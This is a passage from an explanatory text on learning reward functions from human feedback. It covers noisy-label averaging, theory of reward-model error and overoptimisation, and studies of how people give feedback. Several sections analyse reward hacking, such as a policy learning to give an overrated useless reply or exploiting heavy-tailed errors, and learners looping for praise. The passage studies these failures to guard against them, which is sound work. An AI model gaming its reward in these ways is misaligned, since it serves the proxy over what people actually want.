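A trainer can also compensate for the way the formula shrinks labels. Zhu and colleagues point out that a teacher who knows a learner pulls its estimates towards zero can exaggerate the labels. Nexi adds up credits from several presses, so a double approval for going forward at 0.5 would count as +2. In the example, this moves the boundary from 0.40 to 0.35 without a label at any new position. It works only for a trainer who knows that the boundary is too far out, since a double approval at a different position could move a boundary that was already correct.

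### Averaging away random mistakes

Trainers make mistakes, and averaging over more neighbours reduces the effect of each one. To see by how much, suppose a situation has two actions, one right and one wrong, and all the neighbours are close enough that distance doesn't matter. Correct labels are +1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one, and each label has an independent 20% chance of being flipped.

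With k = 1, the wrong action scores strictly higher only if both labels are flipped, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If exactly one is flipped, which happens 32% of the time, the actions tie. In general, the wrong action scores higher when more than half of the 2k labels are flipped, and the actions tie when exactly half are.

| k | Labels per action needed on Nexi | Wrong action scores higher | Tie |
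|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4% | 32% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.7% | 15% |
| 5 | 25 | 0.64% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.06% | 0.2% |

Nexi repeated its last action in a tie, so a tie could leave it doing the wrong thing. If a coin toss broke ties instead, the robot would choose wrongly 20% of the time at k = 1 and about 2% at k = 5. The 20% equals the rate of flipped labels, and more data would not reduce it. In *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016) proved a corresponding result for sorting cases into two classes. When a definite rule determines the true class, the error of a method that copies the single nearest label approaches the flip rate as it gets more labels.

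These figures assume that mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions. Nexi's errors while the cameras had lost the object were not independent. Mistakes that tend to go in one direction cause a different problem, which Gao and colleagues also analyse. Suppose that careful trainers would approve of a borderline action 45% of the time, so disapproval is the majority view. If 20% of disapprovals are recorded as approvals and no approvals are recorded as disapprovals, the recorded approval rate is 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55, or 56%. A larger k would then increase the software's confidence in the wrong majority. Mistakes can reverse the majority in this way only where opinion is already fairly evenly divided, which is most likely in the edge region.

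### What a larger k costs

The *Nearest Neighbors* documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, notes that a larger k generally suppresses noise but makes boundaries less distinct. According to *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025), the boundaries blur because averaging more labels requires using points further away, where the right answer may be different.

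With the original eight labels, the prediction for going forward at x = 0.1, where the trainer disapproved of it, depends on k. With k = 1 it is −1. With k = 2 it is −0.1, because the approval at 0.5 cancels most of the disapproval. It rises to 0.18 with k = 3 and to 0.38 with all five labels.

If the software also averages all three labels for staying, the prediction for staying at x = 0.1 is 0.375, just below 0.38, so the robot would go forward at the one spot where the trainer had told it not to. The learned boundary would move from 0.40 to about 0.06, and the robot would drive on until it was almost touching the object. All eight labels are correct and the software still has them, but averaging loses nearly all of the information about where the rule changes.

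The best k therefore depends on how noisy the labels are and how finely the rule varies, and both can differ from place to place. Touza, Guidedi and Kolyang (2026), in *Evolutionary Adaptive Neighborhood Learning*, tested this on an artificial map with two halves. One half was a checkerboard with correct labels, where a small k works best. The other had a single straight boundary and a controlled share of flipped labels, which favours a large k. With 1,200 labelled points and no noise, the best single k was about 4 on average. With 20% of the labels in the noisy half flipped, it rose to 16, and averaging over more neighbours blurred the checkerboard. Nexi's square-root rule would have set k to 34 in both cases because it ignores noise.

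Choosing k separately for each place raised accuracy on the artificial map by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points over the best single k, but the average gain on twelve public data sets was only 0.01 points. Touza and colleagues found that most of the improvement on the training data came from fitting chance patterns. A trainer who has given a few dozen labels would have even less information for deciding where a large k is safe.

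### Corners without labels

On Nexi, shrinking labels with distance was too weak to protect against this kind of reach. Of the two shrinking factors, 1 − d/2 and 1/(1 + 5d), the first is larger when d is between 0 and 1.8, because (1 − d/2) × (1 + 5d) = 1 + 4.5d − 2.5d², which is greater than 1 in that range.

Nexi's recorded cases lay within a square whose diagonal is about 1.41, so even a label from the opposite corner kept 29% of its value. Because the factor is positive throughout the square, it never turns an approval into a disapproval or the reverse.

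The second factor, 1/(1 + 5d), matters only well outside the square. On its own, 1 − d/2 would be negative when d exceeds 2, and a distant disapproval would count as approval. The second factor prevents this because it is always positive.

Suppose the trainer has approved once of going forward, in one corner of the square, and has given no other labels. In the opposite corner, which the robot has never visited, the predicted reward is 0.29 for going forward and 0 for every other action, so the robot goes forward. If the single label had been a disapproval, the prediction for going forward would be −0.29 and the robot would choose one of the other actions.

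Labels larger than 1 can affect the choice from even further away. A label of +3 from the opposite corner still counts as 0.88, more than the 0.85 from a single approval of another action at a distance of only 0.3.

Another option is to ignore labels beyond a fixed distance. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* describes such a method, which predicts zero when no label is within range. In the empty corner, all of the robot's actions would then tie at zero, and under Nexi's rule it would repeat its previous action, so a robot that entered the corner driving forward would keep driving forward.

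## What theory says about small errors and wrong choices

In the worked example, a robot turned on the spot because of one mistaken label and one untried action. Theorists study the same problem for reward models in general, including ones that score thousands of possible answers. Their results concern the error e:

e = predicted reward − intended reward

The error is the predicted reward minus the intended reward, so it is positive when the model overrates an option and negative when it underrates one. Liu and colleagues define the error as intended minus predicted reward, although they describe the harmful errors as positive.

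### Why the top choice is usually overrated

An option can have a high predicted reward because it is good or because the model overrates it. The option with the highest prediction usually ranks first for both reasons.

Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers to a prompt, and a learned model picks the one with the highest predicted reward. The predicted reward is the intended reward plus an error. Suppose also that these two parts are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The predicted reward then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer has an average predicted reward of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Intended reward and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each makes up half of that score.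 The model therefore overrates the chosen answer by about 1.77 on average, even though its average error over all possible answers is zero.

| Number of answers | Predicted reward of the chosen answer | Its intended reward | Intended reward of the best answer available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

If the two variances differ, the error's share of the winning score equals its share of the total variance. For example, halving the error's standard deviation cuts that share from 50% to 20%.

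In this example, the answer with the highest prediction is still much better than average, and it improves as the number of answers grows. But regret also grows, from 0.45 with 10 answers to 1.13 with 10,000.

*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) calls the average error of the selected answer the "hacking gap" and warns that a high win rate does not imply low regret. The best of n answers has a higher predicted reward than one further answer from the same chatbot with probability n/(n + 1), or 99% when n is 100. The same reward model selects the best answer and scores the comparison, so the win rate would be 99% even if its scores were random.

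### When extreme errors are more common

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. They are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose an answer has a predicted reward of 10, which is the sum of its intended reward and an error. If both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the most likely split is 5 and 5, which is about 72 billion times as likely as an intended reward of 0 and an error of 10. If the intended reward is still normal but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1, an intended reward of 0 and an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as 5 and 5. In that case, the high score is probably almost all error.

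Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both cases in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, assuming the intended reward and the error are independent. Suppose a machine accepts only answers whose predicted reward is above some threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and the intended reward a much lighter one, raising the threshold far enough leaves answers no better on average than those picked at random. If the error has a light enough tail and the intended reward has no upper limit, the accepted answers keep getting better as the threshold rises.

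Heavy tails also weaken the usual penalty on a policy that drifts from the starting chatbot. Developers measure drift by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new policy gives. With the 1/x³ errors above, the model overrates one in a billion of the chatbot's ordinary answers by more than 1,000. If training raises the share of such answers to 1%, the average predicted reward increases by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If the policy instead gives an answer that the model overrates by more than a million once in every 100,000 answers, the gain is still at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. In both cases the chatbot otherwise behaves as before, so the intended reward hardly changes.

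Training will not necessarily find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward prevents the problem. They examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts looked roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random text were harder to classify. A search for inputs with unusually high scores found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 and gained less than 0.03 in reward. This is reassuring about those two models, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers could observe only the scores, not the errors. They also think that errors in practice probably depend on the intended reward, in which case their positive results may not hold.

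### Coverage and bounds on regret

A single overrated answer can be enough to mislead a chatbot, even if the reward model looks nearly perfect in tests. Suppose the reward model is exactly right about every answer except one, a fluent but useless reply that the chatbot gives once in 10,000 times. The intended rewards of the other answers have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The useless reply also has an intended reward of 0, but the reward model predicts 10.

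On the chatbot's ordinary answers, the reward model's mean squared error is 10²/10,000, or 0.01, and it ranks 99.99% of pairs correctly. If the chatbot generates 100 answers and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, the useless reply is among them 1% of the time. With 10,000 answers, that rises to 63%. A policy trained to maximise the predicted reward, with no penalty for drift, would give the useless reply every time, and the mean squared error on its answers would be 100.

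The error grew by a factor of 10,000 because the new policy gives the useless reply 10,000 times as often as the old one did. To limit regret, we therefore need an assumption about coverage, namely that the answers the policy favours also appear reasonably often among the labelled ones. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a bound of this kind:

regret ≤ (β/2) × (largest probability ratio) × (variance of e among labelled answers)

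Here β sets how strongly training favours a high reward over staying close to the starting chatbot, and regret includes the penalty for drift. The ratio is how often a policy gives an answer divided by how often that answer comes up for labelling. The theorem uses the largest value of this ratio across all answers and across the policies trained on the predicted reward, the intended reward, and every blend of the two. It assumes that the set of possible answers is finite, that training finds the exact optimum for each reward, and that every answer the starting chatbot can give has some chance of being labelled.

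With β at 1, a largest ratio of 100 and an error variance of 0.01, regret is at most 0.5. The bound depends on the variance of the error, so it correctly stays the same when an error raises every score by the same amount. Labelling answers that the trained policy is likely to give helps because it lowers the ratio, and therefore the bound.

More labels can't make up for cases that are missing from the data. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) considers machines that learn from a fixed record of situations and actions. If the best policy depends on a combination of features that never varies in the record, no strategy for choosing which cases to label can recover that combination's effect. For example, if a robot vacuum's record comes only from carpeted rooms, labelling more of it won't help the vacuum learn about glossy tiles.

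Poor coverage also limits what any method of choosing among answers can guarantee. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measured how well the starting chatbot covers a better policy by averaging the ratio of the two policies' probabilities over the better policy's answers. If the better policy always gives an answer that the chatbot gives once in 100 times, this coefficient C is 100. They proved that, for any method and any C of at least 16 that is possible for the chatbot, there are cases in which

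regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × mean squared error)

With C at 100 and a mean squared error of 0.01, that is 0.25, on a scale that may run only from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues also proved that picking the best of N answers eventually gets worse in some cases as N increases, as it did with the useless reply but not with the normal errors in the earlier table. Their own method limits how far the choice can move towards answers the chatbot rarely gives. It achieves the best possible guarantee and does not get worse as N grows.

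### Choosing cautiously

A greedy choice needs labels even on bad options, because any option without them might be overrated. Lee and colleagues contrast this with pessimistic choice, which lowers an option's score when that score is uncertain. Their guarantee for greedy choice requires data that cover every policy, while their guarantee for pessimistic choice requires coverage only of the policy used for comparison. However, pessimistic choice also requires the designer to know how the data were generated and to have a useful upper limit on how badly the best available model fits.

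*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that removes the need to know how the answers were generated. It splits the comparisons into separate sets, trains a policy on each, and gives an answer a high probability only if all the policies do. The same idea can be applied to scores. If three models score one answer at 8, 8 and 2 and another at 6, 6 and 5, averaging favours the first answer, but the more cautious rule of using the lowest score favours the second.

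Their theorem assumes finite numbers of prompts and answers, a bounded intended reward, and people who choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. With high probability, regret compared with any given policy is then at most proportional to

√(C × number of prompts × (number of answers)² / number of comparisons)

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward. C measures how well the data cover that one policy. Quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound. But answers of just 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 already give 10⁶⁰ possibilities, so the formula can't give a useful figure for a real chatbot. Its value is in showing that good coverage of one good policy can be enough.

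### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A machine may also encounter situations that its designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on lawns and paths, but it later encounters lava. Her reward function doesn't penalise lava, so the robot drives through it.

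Their remedy is to treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the environments she has in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(skill × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in the training environment)

"Skill" is how good the designer is assumed to be at this task. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

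Suppose the true reward for crossing lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The training environment contains no lava, so Alice's choice provides no evidence for one value over another, and all three remain equally likely. There is much stronger evidence that she prefers dirt to grass, because a different preference would have led to different behaviour during her tests.

A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava but plans for the average would still take a shortcut through it, because the three possible values average 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning, which avoids places where the possible rewards differ widely. In simulation, their robot avoided lava even when the designer had provided no way to identify it and the robot had to work from raw sensor readings. In another case, two sensors agreed throughout training but later disagreed about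 some cells. A robot that took the stated reward literally went to those cells, while the risk-averse robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

The method requires a range of possible true rewards that includes the feature that matters, and information about which environments the designer had in mind. Caution also has a drawback, since the robot would be just as wary of a wooden bridge if Alice had never tested one. Alice wrote her reward function by hand, but the same reasoning applies to a learned reward model, because feedback also comes from a limited set of cases.

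### Wrong assumptions about people

Every method of learning a reward must assume something about how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Barla and colleagues, for instance, assume the Bradley-Terry model. No such assumption will be exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much a small error in the assumption matters. They studied learning from demonstrations, where a person performs the task and the method finds the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable.

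Their negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any data set and any assumed model of the person, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like in every situation, but whose learned reward is badly wrong. The squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible settings of those parameters. If the parameters are unbounded, the error can be arbitrarily large.

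The construction changes the probabilities of only the recorded actions. If a driver once steered at 12.30 degrees, the constructed driver has a sharp peak in probability at 12.30 but not at 12.31. The peak is too narrow to affect the driver's overall behaviour much, but it completely changes how well each possible reward explains the record. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely in practice.

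Their positive result rules out these peaks by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, for both the real person and the model. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes a person less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more attractive again. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

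where c measures how strong the curvature is. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the bound. Because the bound is on the squared error, the corresponding limit on the distance between the parameters falls by only about 29%.

The condition can fail even in a simple navigation task. Hong and colleagues found that in most of their experiments, on grid worlds and a lunar landing game with both simulated and real people, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward. But the theorem doesn't bound regret, and they point out that some environments can amplify a small difference between two reward functions into very different results.

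### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Parameters are also a poor basis for comparison because very different reward functions can prescribe the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number makes no difference to the best policy. Neither does potential shaping, which adds the following amount whenever the machine moves from situation s to situation s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

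Here Φ assigns a number to each situation, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the machine gives a reward one step later. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 near a door and 0 far from it. Moving from far to near adds 0.9 × 10 − 0, or 9. Each later step spent near the door adds 0.9 × 10 − 10, or −1. Over an endless run, these discounted penalties sum to −9 and cancel the bonus. Staying far away adds 0 at every step, so its total is also 0.

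In 2020 Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance that ignores these differences, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, explain that it first removes potential shaping by adjusting each reward with average rewards for moves from s, from s′ and from situations in general. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a sample of moves and converts it into a distance:

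distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

EPIC calculates its averages by combining situations at random, including pairs that no real move connects. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward model was not trained on anything like this, so its prediction is arbitrary and makes the distance unreliable. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of how the environment behaves to sample moves that are at least close to possible. In two simulated tasks, one with several moving agents and one with a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of the resulting policies much better than the other distances they tested. DARD requires a model of the environment and is best suited to cases in which the environment will not change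 much after training.

Both distances compare two reward functions, so researchers can use them to measure how well a learned model matches the intended reward only when they know the intended reward for every move in the sample. A small distance between two learned models shows that they agree, but both may have learned the same mistake.

A small distance from the intended reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, because the distance is calculated from a correlation, which averages over the sample. In the useless-reply example, the correlation over the chatbot's ordinary answers is about 0.995, so the distance is only 0.05. A policy trained on that model without a penalty would still give the useless reply every time.

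### Accurate models that train slowly

A case with two answers shows why a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy arbitrarily slowly, as Razin and colleagues proved. If a chatbot gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise, the usual training method strengthens its preference for A in proportion to

p × (1 − p) × (r(A) − r(B))

With p at 0.5, a gap of 1 between the scores gives 0.25, and a gap of 0.02 gives 0.005. Both reward models rank A first, but training on the second is 50 times slower at this point. Multiplying all the scores by 50 would fix this simple case. It would not help much if the model also gave widely different scores to answers that the chatbot almost never produces, because those scores would span most of the scale.

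Razin and colleagues therefore measure reward variance, or how much the predicted reward varies among the answers a chatbot is likely to give. They prove that the minimum time to raise the expected reward by a given amount scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so an eightfold reduction in variance doubles it.

They tested this on a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the reference reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the chatbot's own answers and answers from other sources. They also made a version of the reference reward with the same ranking but smaller gaps between scores, and put all seven models on a common scale. Four are shown here.

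| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on the chatbot's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Model trained only on answers from other sources | 0.314 | 59% |
| Reference reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Reference reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The version with smaller gaps improved the chatbot significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, using one of the learned models raised the reference reward faster than training on the reference reward itself. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in reference reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and overall accuracy was 0.94, higher than with either alone. These correlations exclude the reference reward itself,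 and the six remaining models are too few for precise estimates.

Accuracy becomes more important as training continues. With the learned models, the reference reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. Reward variance also depends on the chatbot. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several chatbots, the best one differed from chatbot to chatbot. One model had the highest variance for every chatbot, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in the reference reward.

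## Studies of how people give feedback

Several of the guarantees above assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers have tested such assumptions by having people train virtual dogs, rate robots and compare chatbot answers. The results show how far feedback departs from the intended rule before anyone fits a reward model to it.

Some departures are random slips, such as pressing the wrong button, which the same person probably wouldn't repeat. Others are systematic, meaning that the same person, or most people, would repeat them in the same circumstances. As the worked example showed, averaging over more data reduces the effect of random slips but leaves systematic departures in place.

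### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can measure random slips by showing people the same thing twice. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) had 90 online workers rate 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. The workers were not told that the second hundred clips were identical to the first. Half of them rated each clip "good" or "bad" (binary feedback), and the other half rated it from 0 to 10 (scalar feedback).

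| Type of feedback | Agreement with own earlier rating | Agreement if ratings were random |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

The last column shows the calculated result for someone who picks every option equally often. Scalar feedback looks far less reliable if only exact matches count, but the difference disappears if ratings within two points of each other also count as matches. Whether a two-point difference matters depends on how close the actions are in quality.

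Some of the inconsistency was systematic. For 74 of the 90 workers, the average rating shifted noticeably between the two halves, and 48 of them became more generous. Workers also used the scale differently from one another. A typical scalar rater's pattern of ratings differed significantly from those of 84% of the other scalar raters, compared with 58% for binary raters.

Yu and colleagues then trained robots with TAMER on each worker's feedback. Their correction method, STEADY, sorts a person's numbers into a higher and a lower group, treats the groups as approval and disapproval, and gives more weight to numbers that clearly belong to their group. On a scale from −50 to 14, robots trained on corrected numbers scored on average 4.22 points higher than robots trained on binary feedback and 5.12 points higher than robots trained on the raw numbers minus five. In this one simple task, scalar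 feedback was more useful than binary feedback, but only after a correction for how each person used the scale.

People comparing chatbot answers also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". If slips are independent and equally likely both times, and people rarely call the answers equal, 68% agreement implies a slip rate of 20%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The worked example, where averaging removed most of the wrong choices, uses this rate.

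The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons. This gives a cleaner test but leaves out the close cases, which are the hardest to get right.

Repeating a question also can't reveal a mistake that someone makes both times, so a person who has misunderstood the task can still give perfectly consistent answers. People don't always notice when a recorded preference isn't theirs, either. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators didn't notice that researchers had swapped their choices, and that reward models trained on unstable labels showed no visible change on the standard measures.

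### Feedback that depends on the learner's behaviour

TAMER assumes that an action in a given situation deserves the same feedback throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares.

The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and programmed the dog to behave that way in the first two rounds. Bad dogs walked through the green squares, alright dogs took an unnecessarily long route around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the long route. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats.

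The first step of the third round was the same for everyone, but participants rated it +9.8 on average after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. They approved of the step when it was an improvement and disapproved of it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as it currently does. V is the total it can expect if it follows its current behaviour from s onward. Feedback of this kind is positive for actions better than the learner's usual choice and falls to zero as a good action becomes routine.

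The ratings don't follow this formula exactly. If the dog always takes the long route, that route has an advantage of zero, yet participants rated it −18.3. The formula also predicts the harshest ratings after good behaviour, but those ratings were slightly (not significantly) milder than the ones after alright behaviour. The experiment is therefore better evidence that feedback depends on the learner's behaviour than that it equals the advantage.

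To see what this does to a model with fixed rewards, suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the long route 5 and the shortest route 10. The trainer's feedback is the value of the route the dog takes minus the value of its usual route. A dog that usually crosses the green squares gets +5 when it tries the long route and +10 when it first tries the shortest one. Once the shortest route becomes its usual route, the feedback for taking it falls to 0.

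A fixed-reward model averages these labels. After one +10 and two zeros, the average for the shortest route is 3.3, below the 5 for the long route. A greedy dog therefore goes back to the long route, and the trainer has to disapprove again to correct it, despite having made no mistakes. Software that ignores silence, as in the Mario study, would avoid this problem if the trainer stopped pressing, but not if the praise became weaker.

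MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for feedback of this kind. COACH uses feedback to update the policy directly, without fitting a reward model. Positive feedback makes the latest action more probable, negative feedback makes it less probable, and zero feedback leaves the policy unchanged. The method divides each adjustment by the action's current probability, so an action doesn't gain an advantage merely because the learner takes it often.

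If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve, although a very different policy might be better. The researchers used COACH to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot robot, which made a decision every 33 milliseconds based on camera images. They also describe a robot trained with TAMER that unlearned a behaviour because the trainer's praise had tapered off.

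### Praise as a comment on an action

A trainer who gives a dog a treat may expect the dog to work for more treats, or may mean "that was right". In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task in which these two meanings lead to different behaviour. On a grid of nine squares, a dog has to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden.

In their first experiment, 39 people rated all 24 possible moves on a scale from −1 to +1. The researchers added up the ratings along a six-move loop that followed the path, cut back through the garden and returned to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and the average was +1.20. A machine that maximises total reward would therefore keep walking this loop instead of finishing, unless it heavily discounts future rewards. Knox and Stone had described this problem for tasks with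 a goal.

The dog would still go round in circles even if the reward model predicted every rating perfectly, because people meant their ratings as comments on single moves. When asked, 92% of participants said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, so they weren't assuming that dogs are short-sighted.

Nexi's greedy choice avoids such loops, but it would not work well with everyone's feedback. Seventeen people approved of moves along the path to the house and disapproved of the others. Another seventeen tended to approve of any move that stayed on the path, even one away from the house. A model trained on their feedback can predict almost the same reward for walking back as for walking towards the house. Only one person gave feedback suited to a machine that maximises total reward.

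In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog improved until it made no mistakes on days six and seven, then walked the loop on day eight. The total for the loop was still positive for 24 people, with an average of +0.67. Praise for correct moves declined as the dog improved but didn't fall to zero, so these trainers followed the advantage formula only partly. COACH relies on trainers being able to track the learner's ability, and these trainers tracked it well, with an average correlation of 0.93 between their estimates and the dog's programmed skill.

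Researchers programmed the dogs' movements in both studies. That made the comparisons fair, but meant nobody could find out whether trainers would have stopped a real learner after a few laps.

### Two accounts of a preference

A person comparing two clips of a robot may judge what happened in each clip or how good the robot's decisions were. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) compares two formulas, one for each kind of judgement.

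The usual formula uses partial return, the sum of the rewards within a clip. Their alternative uses regret, which for an environment without chance events is

regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards + V\*(end))

V\* is the highest total reward obtainable from a situation onwards. Regret is zero if every action in the clip was optimal. The researchers predict preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, using either the partial return or minus the regret as each clip's score.

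Suppose a delivery van loses one point per step and starts four steps from its destination. In the first clip it drives two steps closer, and in the second it drives two steps further away. The partial return is −2 in both clips, so the usual formula predicts an even split. The regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 for the first clip and −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4 for the second, so the regret formula predicts that 98% of people would prefer the first.

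Regret compares each action with the best one available, while COACH's advantage compares it with the learner's current behaviour. Under the regret formula, the dog's long route would always count against it, even right after it had been crossing the green squares. Both findings can still hold, because someone comparing two isolated clips may not know how the learner usually behaves.

The two formulas also differ in what can be learned from unlimited data. Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose according to regret, the true reward function is identifiable, meaning that the reward function that best fits all possible comparisons has exactly the same optimal policies. Optimal clips have zero regret and all others have more, so the comparisons are enough to identify every optimal action.

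In several settings, preferences based on partial return don't reveal which action is best. Suppose a safe action gives 0 and a gamble gives either a win or −10 with equal probability. Gambling is optimal if the win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. People who always prefer the higher partial return would rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so their choices can't show which action is better. Some randomness in their choices would help, because the frequency of each choice would show how far apart the outcomes are.

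Under partial return, comparisons between clips of equal length also can't show whether a constant has been added to every reward. This is harmless when a chatbot picks one answer to a prompt. But if a task can end early, the constant can change which behaviour is best. For example, if the reward per step changes from −1 to +1, a van that should reach its destination would now get more reward by never arriving.

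To test the formulas on people, the researchers taught participants a delivery game. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step cost a small amount that depended on the road. After excluding participants who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

| Formula | Average prediction loss | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
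|---|---|---|
| Always 50:50 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the loss into a geometric mean. Regret predicted people's choices better, but neither formula came close to predicting them all.

The researchers also trained policies on subsets of the data. With about 180 preferences or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal behaviour. With about 18 to 90, regret did so more often. The comparison partly favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected some of the data to help it. Without that data, partial return led to policies worse than random driving. However, the researchers had also explained the rewards and the game to every participant, which may have helped regret. The regret formula assumes that people can recognise good decisions, and this is less likely in an unfamiliar task.

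### Mistaken beliefs about the environment

People may want the right outcome but misunderstand how actions lead to it. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, studied this in a randomised trial with 211 participants, nearly all from Arizona State University. Participants helped an elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid with holes.

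The researchers randomly assigned a grassy or icy setting, and then a message that the ground was either stable or slippery. The goal was the same for everyone. Nobody saw the elf move, so participants couldn't correct their beliefs by watching. They rated how likely she was to slip on a route beside the holes, and then gave three types of feedback:

- choosing the better of two routes
- dragging points on a planned route to correct it
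- placing obstacles that stopped the elf's plan and forced a new route from there

The researchers scored how close the resulting routes were to the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground. The table shows the effect of the "slippery" message compared with the "stable" one, in standard deviations.

| Setting | Effect on perceived danger | Effect on feedback through perceived danger (95% interval) | Remaining effect on feedback |
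|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1.33 | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.48 |
| Ice | 0.92 | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) | 0.66 |

The last two effects add up to a shift in feedback of about one standard deviation in each setting. The researchers assigned the messages at random, so this is strong evidence that the messages changed the feedback. The split between the two columns is less certain because it depends on a statistical model of how perceived danger relates to feedback. Some participants may also have chosen cautious routes because they thought the message called for them.

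The effects didn't differ significantly between the three types of feedback. They may still have differed, but this result gives no reason to expect that replacing comparisons with corrections would solve the problem.

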